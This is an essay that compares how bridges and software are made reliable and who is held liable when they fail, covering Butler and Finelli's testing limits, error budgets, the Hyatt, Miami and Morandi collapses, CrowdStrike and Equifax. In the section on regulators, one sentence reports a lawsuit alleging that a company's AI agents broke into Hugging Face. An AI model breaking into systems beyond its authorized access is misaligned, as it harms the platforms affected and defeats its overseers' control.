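Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect any single type of system failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. European guidance on the rule explains where the number came from. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided the risk from system faults among them. Like the bridge rules, the limit was based on the record of what already existed.

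For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the target allows each such failure a chance of 3 in a million a year, almost the same as AASHTO's 2.7 in a million for bridges. But bridge engineers can measure the strength of thousands of steel samples and the weight of thousands of trucks to estimate how often a rare overload will fall on a weak beam. A program has no strength that engineers could measure and use in this way.

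*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA researchers, examined what testing could achieve instead. It starts from the fact that a program's defects are present from the beginning, while its input varies. Sensors feed a flight-control program ten or more readings a second, and the program could mishandle any of them. If it mishandles each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is about 1 − e^(−Kpt). For that probability to be one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second, p has to be about 3 in a thousand trillion.

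The simplest way to check such a program is to run it and see whether it fails. If it fails once in a billion hours on average, it has about a 5 percent chance of running for 3 billion hours without failing. So a tester who wants 95 percent confidence that it meets the target needs 3 billion hours with no failures, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years. If the program failed during the test and its makers repaired it, the test would have to start again on the new version.

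Another approach is to track how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its defects, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first and on fewer than one in 1,000 after programmers removed a few defects. If the trend continued, they would need to remove 23 defects to meet the target. But the last one would cause failures so seldom that finding it would take about 340,000 years on average. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

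Testing is more practical for programs that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program handled one input a day and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, the testing would take just over a year. This doesn't help with flight controls, but it shows that the difficulty of testing depends on the program. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability.

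Flight software may still meet the target. A program with no defects that matter would do so easily, but nobody could prove it by running the program. Regulators therefore judge flight software largely by how its makers wrote and checked it.

### Why programs have no safety factor

A bridge that can carry a 40-ton truck can also carry a 39-ton truck, so engineers can test one heavy load and learn about every lighter load of the same kind. Extra steel also protects against many surprises. Programs don't work this way, because a slightly different input can send a program through different instructions. Intrado's emergency-call software worked for every value of its counter up to the limit, then failed on the next one.

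*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017), a history of programming errors written as a classroom discussion, gives a similar example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. A bank's program calculating interest from 1999 to 2000 might then use minus 99 years instead of one. At 2 percent interest, savings of $10,000 would shrink to about $1,400. Making the program "twice as strong" could not have prevented this, because there was no quantity to double.

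Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the 19th century, thought that a program that gave the right answer in three or four simple cases could hardly contain an error. Petricek quotes the remark to show how little trouble Babbage expected from errors. Even a program that only combines two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. Programmers can instead group inputs they expect to behave alike and test one from each group, but they may group them wrongly and miss a defect.

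Structures can also fail abruptly, as when a slender column holds steady under a growing load and then buckles. But engineers usually know which kinds of member do this and can keep the loads well below the point of failure. In software, that point could lie almost anywhere, and programmers often learn where it is only when the program fails.

Adding a spare is also less useful in software. A second steel beam may hold if the first breaks, because even beams from the same mill have slightly different flaws. Copies of a program have the same defects, so they will usually fail on the same input, as the Windows computers that crashed in July 2024 did. Spare copies do help when a machine breaks or loses power.

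Some engineers have tried to get around this by having separate teams write different versions of a program and letting the versions vote on the answer. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the versions failed independently, three of them, each failing once in a million runs and running once a second, would together fail about once in 100 million hours. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent; people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places.

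A good test record would not prove that versions fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, conclude that they were independent, and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Running several versions may still be safer than running one, but nobody can say by how much.

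A small software mistake can also cause disproportionate damage. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital updated its software on every server except one. As Petricek recounts, the firm had reused an old switch for a new purpose, and turning it on revived outdated instructions on the remaining server. That server issued millions of mistaken trades, and the firm lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes. The other servers were working properly, but they couldn't compensate for the faulty one in the way that sound beams might take up the load of a failed beam.

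Programmers do have margins for things that vary smoothly. A company can buy enough servers for twice its expected traffic, which is a true safety factor. Programmers can also limit the damage from a defect. In Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone systems, when one part of a program has an error it can't handle, that part can crash and restart while the rest keeps running. Restarting works well if a rare combination of events caused the crash, but less well if the input that caused it arrives again.

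### Spending an error budget

An online service usually fails often enough for its operators to measure its reliability directly by counting failures. Many operators use an error budget, the amount of failure a team allows itself over a period before it stops releasing changes. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* popularised the idea. A team picks a target, such as answering 99.9 percent of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1 percent is its budget. About 43 minutes of complete outage would use up that budget for a 30-day period.

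Suppose a faulty update breaks one request in five for an hour before the team withdraws it. If traffic is steady, this uses as much of the monthly budget as a complete outage of 12 minutes, which is a little more than a quarter of the budget at 99.9 percent. The team can keep releasing updates, but if it uses up the whole budget, it releases only urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. The programmers, who want to release new features, and the operators, who want the service to stay up, agree on this rule before any dispute arises.

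The book argues against aiming for perfect reliability. Users can't tell a nearly perfect service from a perfect one if their phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does. Higher targets also cost more. In one example, a service that earns $1 million would gain $900 by improving from 99.9 to 99.99 percent reliability, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that.

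JCSS uses much the same reasoning when it compares the price of extra material with the expected loss. But its targets are meant to reflect losses to the public, whereas the $900 includes only the company's own revenue. It leaves out, for example, the loss to a customer who misses a flight because an airline's website was down.

Civil engineers also accept much more risk when a failure would not hurt anyone. For lasting damage that affects a structure's use but not its safety, such as permanent sagging, JCSS suggests a target probability of between 1 and 10 percent per year. A half-hour outage of a shop's checkout page is more like this kind of damage than like a bridge collapse.

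Software teams sometimes go further and treat reliability above the target as a problem. Chubby, a service inside Google that helps other programs coordinate their work, once ran so dependably that programmers began to assume it would never fail. Google's engineers then began deliberately shutting it down in any quarter when it had exceeded its target, which exposed the programs that could not cope without it. Köhler and colleagues also regard surplus strength in structures as waste, because it uses money and materials, but they would recalibrate the rules for future structures rather than weaken existing ones.

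The budget works because the team can see within minutes how much of it a failure is using and can usually undo the cause. It is less useful for rare disasters, because a service could stay within its budget for years and then go down for a day, using up more than two years' allowance. The team also normally sets its own target, with no outside authority to decide whether 99.9 percent is good enough for the people who depend on the service. And some failures don't count against the budget. During a data leak, the service may still answer every request on time.

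## Who answers for it when a bridge falls?

A software team that uses up its error budget usually answers only to its own company. When a bridge collapses, outsiders can order the people responsible to pay damages, revoke their right to practise or, in some cases, send them to prison. The outcome depends on who made the mistake, how bad it was and which country the bridge stood in.

### Who can be responsible

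The engineer who seals a design is personally responsible for it. People injured by a design error can sue the engineer, and usually the engineer's firm, but they generally have to prove negligence. A firm that checks the design can also be negligent if it misses an error that a competent checker would have caught. The contractor is responsible for poor workmanship and for departing from the drawings. Once the bridge opens, the owner has to inspect and maintain it, or pay another organisation to do so.

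Insurers pay much of the damages, because engineers and contractors buy insurance against these claims. Engineers' policies usually don't cover promises that go beyond the standard of care, so an engineer who guarantees a result may have to pay personally if the guarantee isn't met.

Insurance doesn't protect an engineer's licence. In every US state, a licensing board can suspend or revoke it, whether or not anyone sues. Government agencies can also debar a firm, meaning they refuse to let it work on projects they fund. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, although in the United States they generally have to prove something much worse than ordinary negligence.

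### Skill, not perfect results

An often-quoted statement of the standard of care comes from a dispute about a damp basement. The city of Mounds View, Minnesota, hired the architect Kenneth Walijarvi to design an addition to its city hall. When the city raised concerns about moisture during construction, Walijarvi wrote that the design would keep the lower level watertight. Water then seeped in, and the repairs were expensive. The city sued for negligence and also argued that anyone who designs a building implicitly promises that it will be fit for its purpose. If the court had accepted the second argument, the city could have won without proving that Walijarvi was careless.

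The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected that argument in *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi* (1978), so the city had to prove negligence. The court reasoned that architects, engineers, doctors and lawyers work in "somewhat inexact sciences", and that an architect cannot be certain how a structure will respond to natural forces. Clients are therefore entitled to the skill and judgement of similar professionals, but not to "perfect results".

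The court also explained why it would not impose strict liability on architects even though manufacturers already faced it. A manufacturer can test a product before selling it, while an architect normally has one chance to get a building right. By that reasoning, a software company looks more like a manufacturer, since it can test a program as often as it likes before release.

Builders in the same state had a stricter duty than designers. In 1966 the court had upheld damages for a badly built grain store because a construction contract carried an implied promise that the building would be fit for use. A 1977 law, which appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Housing; Statutory Warranties* (1978), required sellers of new homes to guarantee them against major construction defects for ten years.

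Courts have continued to rely on the Walijarvi rule. ConstructionRisk's *Architect Not Liable for Implied Warranty of Habitability* (2016) describes a later appeals court quoting it at length. But the legal scholar Bryan Choi argues in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that American courts have become less willing to let engineers judge one another. Under the traditional rule, a profession's customs largely define adequate care, and another member of the profession usually has to testify about them. Under the ordinary test of reasonable care, a judge or jury can weigh any good evidence that a design was unsafe.

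Choi cites several cases in which courts looked beyond custom:

- After builders used lightweight concrete and a pylon blew over onto a passerby, an appeals court upheld a finding of negligence without requiring an architect or engineer to testify.
- When a stairway collapsed because someone had substituted thinner steel, a court held that ordinary people could understand the mistake.
- In a dispute over a roof with rafters 36 inches apart instead of the customary 24, the court trusted a stress calculation over an architect's testimony about custom. This time the calculation helped the defendant.

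In 1984 the Supreme Court of Kansas even called the work of architects and engineers an exact science, nearly the opposite of what the Minnesota court had said six years earlier. Choi's explanation is that construction science has improved enough for outsiders to tell a reasonable design from an unreasonable one.

Choi concedes that the shift is not uniform and lists many courts that still apply the professional standard, including one in Georgia in 2018. Some of the apparent change may also be a long-running disagreement between courts, since the rafter case (1953) and the concrete case (1966) both came before Walijarvi. Choi's evidence is strongest for mistakes that a calculation can expose, where an engineer can no longer rely on the defence that everyone else does it the same way.

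### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, about a year after the building was finished. They killed 114 people and injured at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals described the events in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran down from the roof through both walkways, and each walkway rested on the rods separately. Havens, the company making the steelwork, ran into fabrication problems and proposed using two sets of rods instead, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

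The joints on the upper walkway then had to hold up both walkways, which together weighed 142,000 pounds. If the two weighed the same, each of the six upper joints would have carried about 12,000 pounds under the original design and about 24,000 after the change, not counting people. The joints had no backup, so the failure of one could bring the walkways down. Even the original design fell short of the city's building code.

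Daniel Duncan was the engineer in direct charge of the work, and Jack Gillum, president of their firm, G.C.E., had put his seal on the drawings. When a technician at the firm asked about the new rods, Duncan said they were basically the same as the old arrangement. He also assured an architect that the change was safe. The court inferred that he had never done the calculations needed to know whether it was.

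The engineers had another chance to find the mistake. Part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole lobby. Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

The state licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found gross negligence, which it defined as conduct showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked both engineers' licences in January 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*. It also revoked the firm's certificate. The court upheld all three revocations in 1988, and neither engineer went to prison.

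The engineers argued that steel fabricators customarily design such joints and that they had expected Havens to design these. The court held that custom was irrelevant because Missouri law made the project engineer responsible for the joints, whoever designed them. Gillum also objected to losing a licence over Duncan's mistakes. But under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any of the plans is responsible for the whole engineering project, except for parts the engineer disclaims in writing. Gillum had made no such disclaimer, and the commission had found Gillum grossly negligent for sealing a drawing without making sure that anyone had reviewed it.

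This put responsibility on people the owner and the public could identify in advance. The responsibility also applied before anything went wrong, because the board was disciplining the engineers for a breach of duty, not for the deaths. The court said the engineers could have lost their licences even if the walkways had never fallen. But the board filed its complaint two and a half years after the collapse, and it might never have learned of the design errors if the walkways had held.

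Discipline can follow an engineer to other states. In 1988 Gillum gave up a Wisconsin licence, and the Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) barred Gillum from reapplying without its permission.

### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the bridge fell because its designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on one joint and the joint's strength. The real load was almost double FIGG's figure, according to the trade publication Construction Dive. At the Hyatt, too, a joint had carried about twice the load its engineers had planned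 for.

Louis Berger, the firm that reviewed the design, missed the errors. The joint then cracked badly before the collapse, which was another warning to everyone involved. Construction Business Owner (2019), summarising the NTSB's findings, says that FIGG's engineer of record, the engineer responsible for the design, did not recognise what the cracks meant and got no independent review of the plan to repair them. Workers were to tighten steel bars inside the cracked part of the bridge. Hours before the bridge fell, FIGG had told others on the project that it was safe, according to Equipment World's *Engineer of collapsed Miami bridge removed from Texas bridge project*. The NTSB's chairman later said the bridge was "screaming at everyone that it was failing", as quoted by Engineering News-Record, a construction magazine.

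The first penalties for the Miami bridge collapse came from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, which cited five companies and proposed fines totaling $86,658 (Insurance Journal, *OSHA Fines Contractors $86K Over Miami Bridge Collapse*, 2018). Lawsuits led to much larger payments. FIGG settled with victims and their families for an undisclosed sum, and the contractor reached a $103 million settlement through bankruptcy court, nearly 1,200 times the proposed fines.

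In 2020 the Federal Highway Administration suspended FIGG and W. Denney Pate, its engineer in charge of the bridge, from federally funded work and proposed to debar both for ten years. A federal judge refused to block the suspensions that August, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment*. In 2021 the government barred the firm until 2029. The agency later proposed to debar the firm's affiliates and their owner, Linda Figg. She and nine companies sued in 2024 to stop the debarment, according to CBS News' *FIU bridge collapse leads to legal fight*.

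Debarment is narrower than losing a licence, because it applies to government work and an engineer can still take private jobs. It can nevertheless be severe for a firm that specialises in bridges, since the federal government helps pay for many of them.

The designer, reviewer and contractor were all involved in this project, so one person's seal could not settle who should have acted on the cracks. An American Society of Civil Engineers committee studied the NTSB's recommendations in *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse* and stressed the need to define roles and responsibilities clearly in "design-build" projects, where a single contract covers both design and construction.

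### The Morandi bridge

The Morandi bridge carried a main motorway through Genoa, Italy. On 14 August 2018, a 200-metre section fell during a rainstorm, killing 43 people. On 16 July 2026, after a four-year trial, a court convicted 32 of the 57 defendants (Barry and Hendrie, *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted*, 2026). The sentences ranged from one year and 11 months to 12 years and totalled more than 177 years (Savonanews, *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza*, 2026), an average of about five and a half years per person.

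The longest sentence went to Giovanni Castellucci, the former chief executive of Autostrade per l'Italia, the company that operated the motorway. Giornale di Brescia's *Ponte Morandi, l'ex ad di Autostrade Castellucci condannato a 12 anni* compares the main sentences with what prosecutors had requested:

| Defendant | Former role | Sentence | Prosecutors' request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giovanni Castellucci | Chief executive, Autostrade | 12 years | 18 years 6 months |
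| Michele Donferri Mitelli | Head of maintenance, Autostrade | 11 years | 15 years 6 months |
| Paolo Berti | Second in command, Autostrade | 5 years 6 months | 12 years 6 months |
| Antonino Galatà | Chief executive, SPEA | 5 years 6 months | 7 years |

SPEA was Autostrade's engineering subsidiary. The court also convicted transport ministry officials who were supposed to supervise the company's safety monitoring. Mauro Coletta, formerly the ministry's director of motorway oversight, was sentenced to five years, according to Sky TG24's *Crollo Ponte Morandi, 8 anni fa la tragedia* (2026).

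Those convicted were largely managers and officials responsible for the bridge's upkeep, though they included engineers. Riccardo Morandi, who designed the bridge, had died in 1989. The defendants blamed a construction defect from the 1960s. In a summary of its reasons, the court agreed that one of the concrete-encased cables holding up the deck had defects, but called the collapse "foreseeable and preventable". The court found, based partly on a 1967 ministry circular, that some defendants at the two companies had failed to do the required monitoring.

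Raffaele Caruso, a lawyer who welcomed the verdict, pointed out that the bridge had three identical pylons. From 1993, the operator had carried out maintenance on two of them, which had shown the same defect. Caruso said that nobody had seriously asked whether the third pylon, which later fell, had it too.

Castellucci's lawyers said they would appeal. They argued that a chief executive must rely on engineers, that Castellucci had relied on some of Italy's best, and that the court should not look for a scapegoat. Gillum and Duncan had similarly tried to pass responsibility to the steel fabricator, but Missouri law ruled that out by attaching responsibility to the engineer's seal. Castellucci had sealed nothing, so the Italian court had to decide what a manager should have known and done. The court had 90 days to issue its full written reasons, with a possible extension, according to Engineering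 News-Record's *Italian Court Convicts 32 in Morandi Bridge Collapse Case*. The verdicts are not final, because Italian defendants can appeal twice.

Autostrade and its subsidiary avoided trial by paying about €30 million to settle the case against them, after compensating victims and adopting new compliance procedures. The settlement also spared them a possible ban from public contracts, the kind of penalty FIGG received.

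### How countries differ

Italian prosecutors can charge people with causing a collapse through negligence, and in Genoa they pursued executives and civil servants as well as engineers. In the two American cases, the main consequences were lawsuits, lost licences and debarment. But the Genoa court was judging decades of neglect, while the American engineers made design mistakes and missed warnings over a much shorter time. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the facts.

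American law also protects some of the people who supervise public works. Holland (2015), in *Private Engineering Firm That Functioned as City Engineer Entitled to Official Immunity*, describes a storm drain that a private firm designed and approved while acting as a city's engineer. About ten years later, heavy rain damaged a neighbour's home, and the neighbour sued the city. The courts dismissed the negligent design claim because the firm had the immunity of a public official and the city shared it. The neighbour therefore could not recover damages for the design, even if it had been careless. This was a civil claim for property damage, so it doesn't mean that an American official would escape prosecution over 43 deaths.

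In France, by contrast, the civil code makes architects, engineers and builders strictly liable to the owner for ten years if a defect threatens a structure's solidity or makes it unfit for use. For most buildings, they must also carry insurance against these claims. French designers therefore bear a risk that the Minnesota court in Walijarvi thought fairer to leave with the client.

### What fear of liability does to engineers

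Engineers who face lawsuits and prosecution may take more care, or they may simply try to protect themselves. Doctors who worry about being sued sometimes order tests their patients don't need, a practice known as defensive medicine. In *Individual Liability and the Development of Defensive Engineering in Professional Practice*, Maslen, Hayes and colleagues (2020) asked 275 Australian engineers whether they did something similar, and found that defensive practice was already established. The engineers responded to the risk of personal liability mainly by using extra resources and relying more on routine. Some defensive habits were more harmful in medicine than in engineering.

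The survey can't show whether this makes structures safer. It relied on engineers' own accounts of what they did, and those worried about liability may have been more likely to answer. Extra resources could mean a useful second check, such as the independent review that nobody obtained for the repair plan in Miami, or steel and paperwork that add cost but no safety. Routine helps less when a structure behaves in an unfamiliar way, and the bridge designer Gerard Fox thought most failures began with such behavior.

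## Who answers for it when software fails or data leaks?

Programmers have less reason to practise defensively than those Australian engineers did. Nobody seals an ordinary program, so an injured person can usually sue only the company that made it. In the United States, that person may have to get past a licence agreement, the economic loss rule and a dispute over whether software is a product, and after a data leak may also have to prove concrete harm. Many cases end before a court considers whether anyone was careless.

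### What customers agree to

To use most programs, a customer must first accept a licence agreement, often by clicking a button. Typically, the company provides the program "as is", makes no promise that it will work, and limits any compensation to roughly what the customer paid. American law generally permits this. Sellers of goods implicitly promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use, but they can cancel that promise with conspicuous wording, and many courts apply the same rules to software.

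A licence can limit what a software maker owes for a defect. In 1993 the contractor M. A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a defect in the program made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the defect and had sent a corrected version to some customers. But its licence capped its liability at the licence fee, and the Washington Supreme Court enforced the cap in 2000, even though Mortenson said it had never seen the terms.

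Such clauses don't always protect the company. Courts presume that a clause excluding liability for injuries to consumers is unfair, and many refuse to enforce a cap if the company committed fraud or was grossly negligent. A licence binds only the people who accepted it. Engineers also negotiate caps on what they owe their clients, but the drivers under the Miami bridge had not agreed to any cap.

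### When the loss is only money

A customer who can't win under the contract might sue for negligence instead. If the customer has lost only money, the economic loss rule usually blocks the suit and leaves the customer with only its contract claims. In 1986 the US Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that broke down and damaged only themselves. The companies using the ships could not sue the manufacturer for repair costs and lost income, because they could have bargained for a better warranty.

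Courts also worry about claims without limit. If a software failure stops an airline, the losses extend to passengers, hotels, caterers and businesses whose staff miss meetings. Letting all of them sue could bankrupt a company over one mistake. But this argument protects software makers most when their mistakes cause the most widespread losses. The argument that parties can divide the risk by contract is also weak for people who never had a chance to bargain.

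The economic loss rule protects engineers as well. In 1994 the Washington Supreme Court, which later ruled against Mortenson, stopped a contractor from suing a school's architect and structural engineer over delays that the contractor blamed on poor plans. The court has since narrowed the rule. So part of the contrast between the two fields comes from the kind of harm their failures cause. Collapses injure people and crush cars, and the rule does not bar suits over either, while most software failures cause only lost time and money.

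When software injures someone, its maker can be held liable much as a builder can. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over the crash of a Toyota Camry that had sped out of control, injuring the driver and killing a passenger. An expert who had studied the car's software testified that defects in it could cause unintended acceleration.

Some states also make exceptions for data leaks. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue the hospital group UPMC for negligence after thieves stole personal data on about 62,000 current and former staff. The court held that an employer that collects such data has a duty to protect it, separate from any contract.

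### Is a program a product?

People physically harmed by a program would often rather bring a strict liability claim than prove negligence. But strict liability applies to products, and American courts disagree about whether standalone software is a product. An influential 1998 summary of American liability law defines a product as a tangible thing, but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

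In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that a risk-scoring program was not a product under New Jersey law. The state's judges had used its scores to decide whom to release before trial, and a man released under the system was accused of killing someone days later. The victim's mother sued the foundation behind the program and lost. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida took a different view of a chatbot app made by Character Technologies. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and at an early stage of the case the judge let her claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

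The dispute over whether software is a product matters less when the program is part of a car or a medical device, because the whole device is clearly a product. Classifying software as a product also wouldn't help a business that has lost only money, since the economic loss rule usually bars strict liability claims for such losses as well.

### What a leak does to a person

People whose data has leaked often haven't accepted a licence from the company that lost it, but they may struggle to show that the leak harmed them. US federal courts can hear a claim only from someone with a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this requirement in a 2021 case against the credit bureau TransUnion, which had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses,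 and those people could sue for that harm. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the company's files.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the risk of future fraud is enough to let people sue after a data leak. In 2015 one court allowed customers of the department store Neiman Marcus to sue after hackers took their card numbers, reasoning that hackers steal such data to misuse it. In February 2021 another rejected a similar claim by a restaurant customer who had cancelled his cards. State courts can sometimes hear claims that federal courts turn away, but a claimant still has to show that a fraud came from this leak rather than one of the many others that exposed the same details.

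### What regulators can do

Regulators don't have to prove an injury to any particular person. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that these can include careless data security. These cases usually end in an order requiring the company to run a security programme, with regular outside assessments, for 20 years.

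The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek heavy penalties from one that breaks an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order. The FTC also has trouble stating exactly what a company must do. In 2018 a court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because a demand for "reasonable" security was too vague to enforce. A building inspector who finds a weak beam can cite a building code, but the FTC had no equivalent code for LabMD's computer security.

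European regulators can fine a company for a first violation. Under the EU's data protection law, the maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In 2024 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €251 million over a 2018 leak that affected about 29 million accounts, or less than €9 an account. Regulators can also reduce a proposed fine before it is final, as Britain's did in 2020 when it cut British Airways' fine over a leak from £183 million to £20 million, partly because of the pandemic. Individuals can claim compensation, and the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a well-founded fear that their data will be misused can be enough.

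Outages usually fall outside both sets of powers, although some industries have their own regulators. After Intrado's emergency-call software failed, the federal communications regulator settled with Intrado for $1.4 million and with CenturyLink, a phone company that relied on the software, for $16 million. American states can also sue. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that a break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

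### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends Falcon new data files that describe signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent a file whose rules used 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

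Earlier files had the same mismatch, but their rules accepted anything in the 21st place, so Falcon never checked it. CrowdStrike's checking program also had a defect, which let the new file pass. The company then sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the 8.5 million crashed computers by hand.

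The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. Delta Air Lines had one of the largest known losses. It cancelled about 7,000 flights, affecting 1.3 million passengers, according to The Express Tribune's *Delta sues CrowdStrike over July outage that caused major flight disruptions* (2024). Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October, claiming that the company had cut corners and the outage had cost Delta more than $500 million, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*.

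CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million, under 2 percent of the claimed loss. They also argued that the economic loss rule barred the negligence claim and that other airlines had recovered much faster. Delta alleged gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care, because a liability cap may not apply to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed that claim to proceed, along with one for computer trespass and part of a fraud claim. She cited Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the error, but she did not decide whether that was true.

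Passengers did worse. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action against CrowdStrike because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025). Congress passed that law to keep states from regulating airlines, but in this case it protected a software company.

Other customers turned to their insurers. United Airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights and claimed tens of millions of dollars in losses, according to Mealey's' *Insurer, Airline File Dueling Coverage Complaints Over CrowdStrike Outage* (2026). In July 2026 it sued Homesite Insurance for $5 million, and Homesite asked the same federal court to rule that it owed nothing. United says Homesite is the only one of its eight cyber insurers to refuse to pay, according to ch-aviation, an aviation news site. Homesite argues that third parties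 have already fully compensated United, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

The US government also investigated Delta, which used the software, over its slow recovery and its treatment of passengers. It closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. The transport department regulates airlines, so it could examine how Delta handled the crisis but had no similar authority over the company whose update caused it.

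### The Equifax leak

Equifax, a credit bureau, collects records of people's debts and sells reports on them to lenders. Most people in its files never chose to deal with it. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free program that Equifax used on its website, announced a serious vulnerability and released a patch. The US government issued a warning the next day, and Equifax told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours.

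Equifax did not patch the website where customers disputed errors in their records, and a scan for vulnerable systems missed it. Attackers broke into the site in May 2017 and stayed for about 11 weeks. Equifax had equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic, but a security certificate the equipment needed had expired months earlier, so the theft went unnoticed. When staff renewed the certificate in late July, they saw the suspicious traffic almost at once. The attackers had taken data on about 147 million people, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers.

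In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million to settle with most states, the FTC and a federal financial regulator over its data leak. Up to $425 million was for the people affected, $175 million was for the states, and $100 million was a penalty paid to the financial regulator. The maximum is less than $5 for each person whose data leaked.

People with documented losses could claim up to $20,000. Everyone else could choose free credit monitoring or, if they already had it, a payment of up to $125. But the settlement initially set aside only $31 million for those payments, enough to pay $125 to 248,000 people. Millions applied, and many received a little over $5 when the money went out in December 2022.

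The leak still produced one of the largest data-breach settlements, partly because the usual legal obstacles were weak. Few of the victims had agreed to a licence that might protect Equifax, and some had already suffered fraud. The federal appeals court that had rejected the restaurant customer's lawsuit approved the Equifax settlement four months later. Americans usually keep the same Social Security number for life, whereas a stolen card can be replaced in days.

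### Was anyone punished?

Equifax's chief executive, Richard Smith, retired less than three weeks after the company announced the leak. He told Congress that one employee had failed to pass on the instruction to install the patch. In Genoa, Castellucci's lawyers similarly argued that a chief executive must rely on staff, but the court convicted him. Prosecutors didn't charge anyone at Equifax with causing the leak, so no American court had to consider the argument in Smith's case.

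Two Equifax employees were convicted of insider trading. Jun Ying, a technology executive, sold shares before the public knew about the leak and went to prison for four months. Prosecutors also charged four members of the Chinese military with stealing the data, but none has stood trial in the United States.

In other cases too, prosecutors have gone after dishonesty more often than carelessness. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was sentenced to three years' probation in 2023 for hiding from the FTC that Uber's data had leaked. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, was sentenced to 40 months in prison for helping to develop software that cheated emissions tests. Civil engineers in the United States rarely go to prison for mistakes either, as the Hyatt case shows. But Gillum and Duncan lost their licences without any proof that they had lied. The programmers who write most software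 have no licence, so they can't be punished this way.

Britain came closer to the civil engineering model in its response to a failure at the bank TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready. They could fine him because British banking rules make named managers personally responsible for particular functions, much as an engineer who seals a design is responsible for it.

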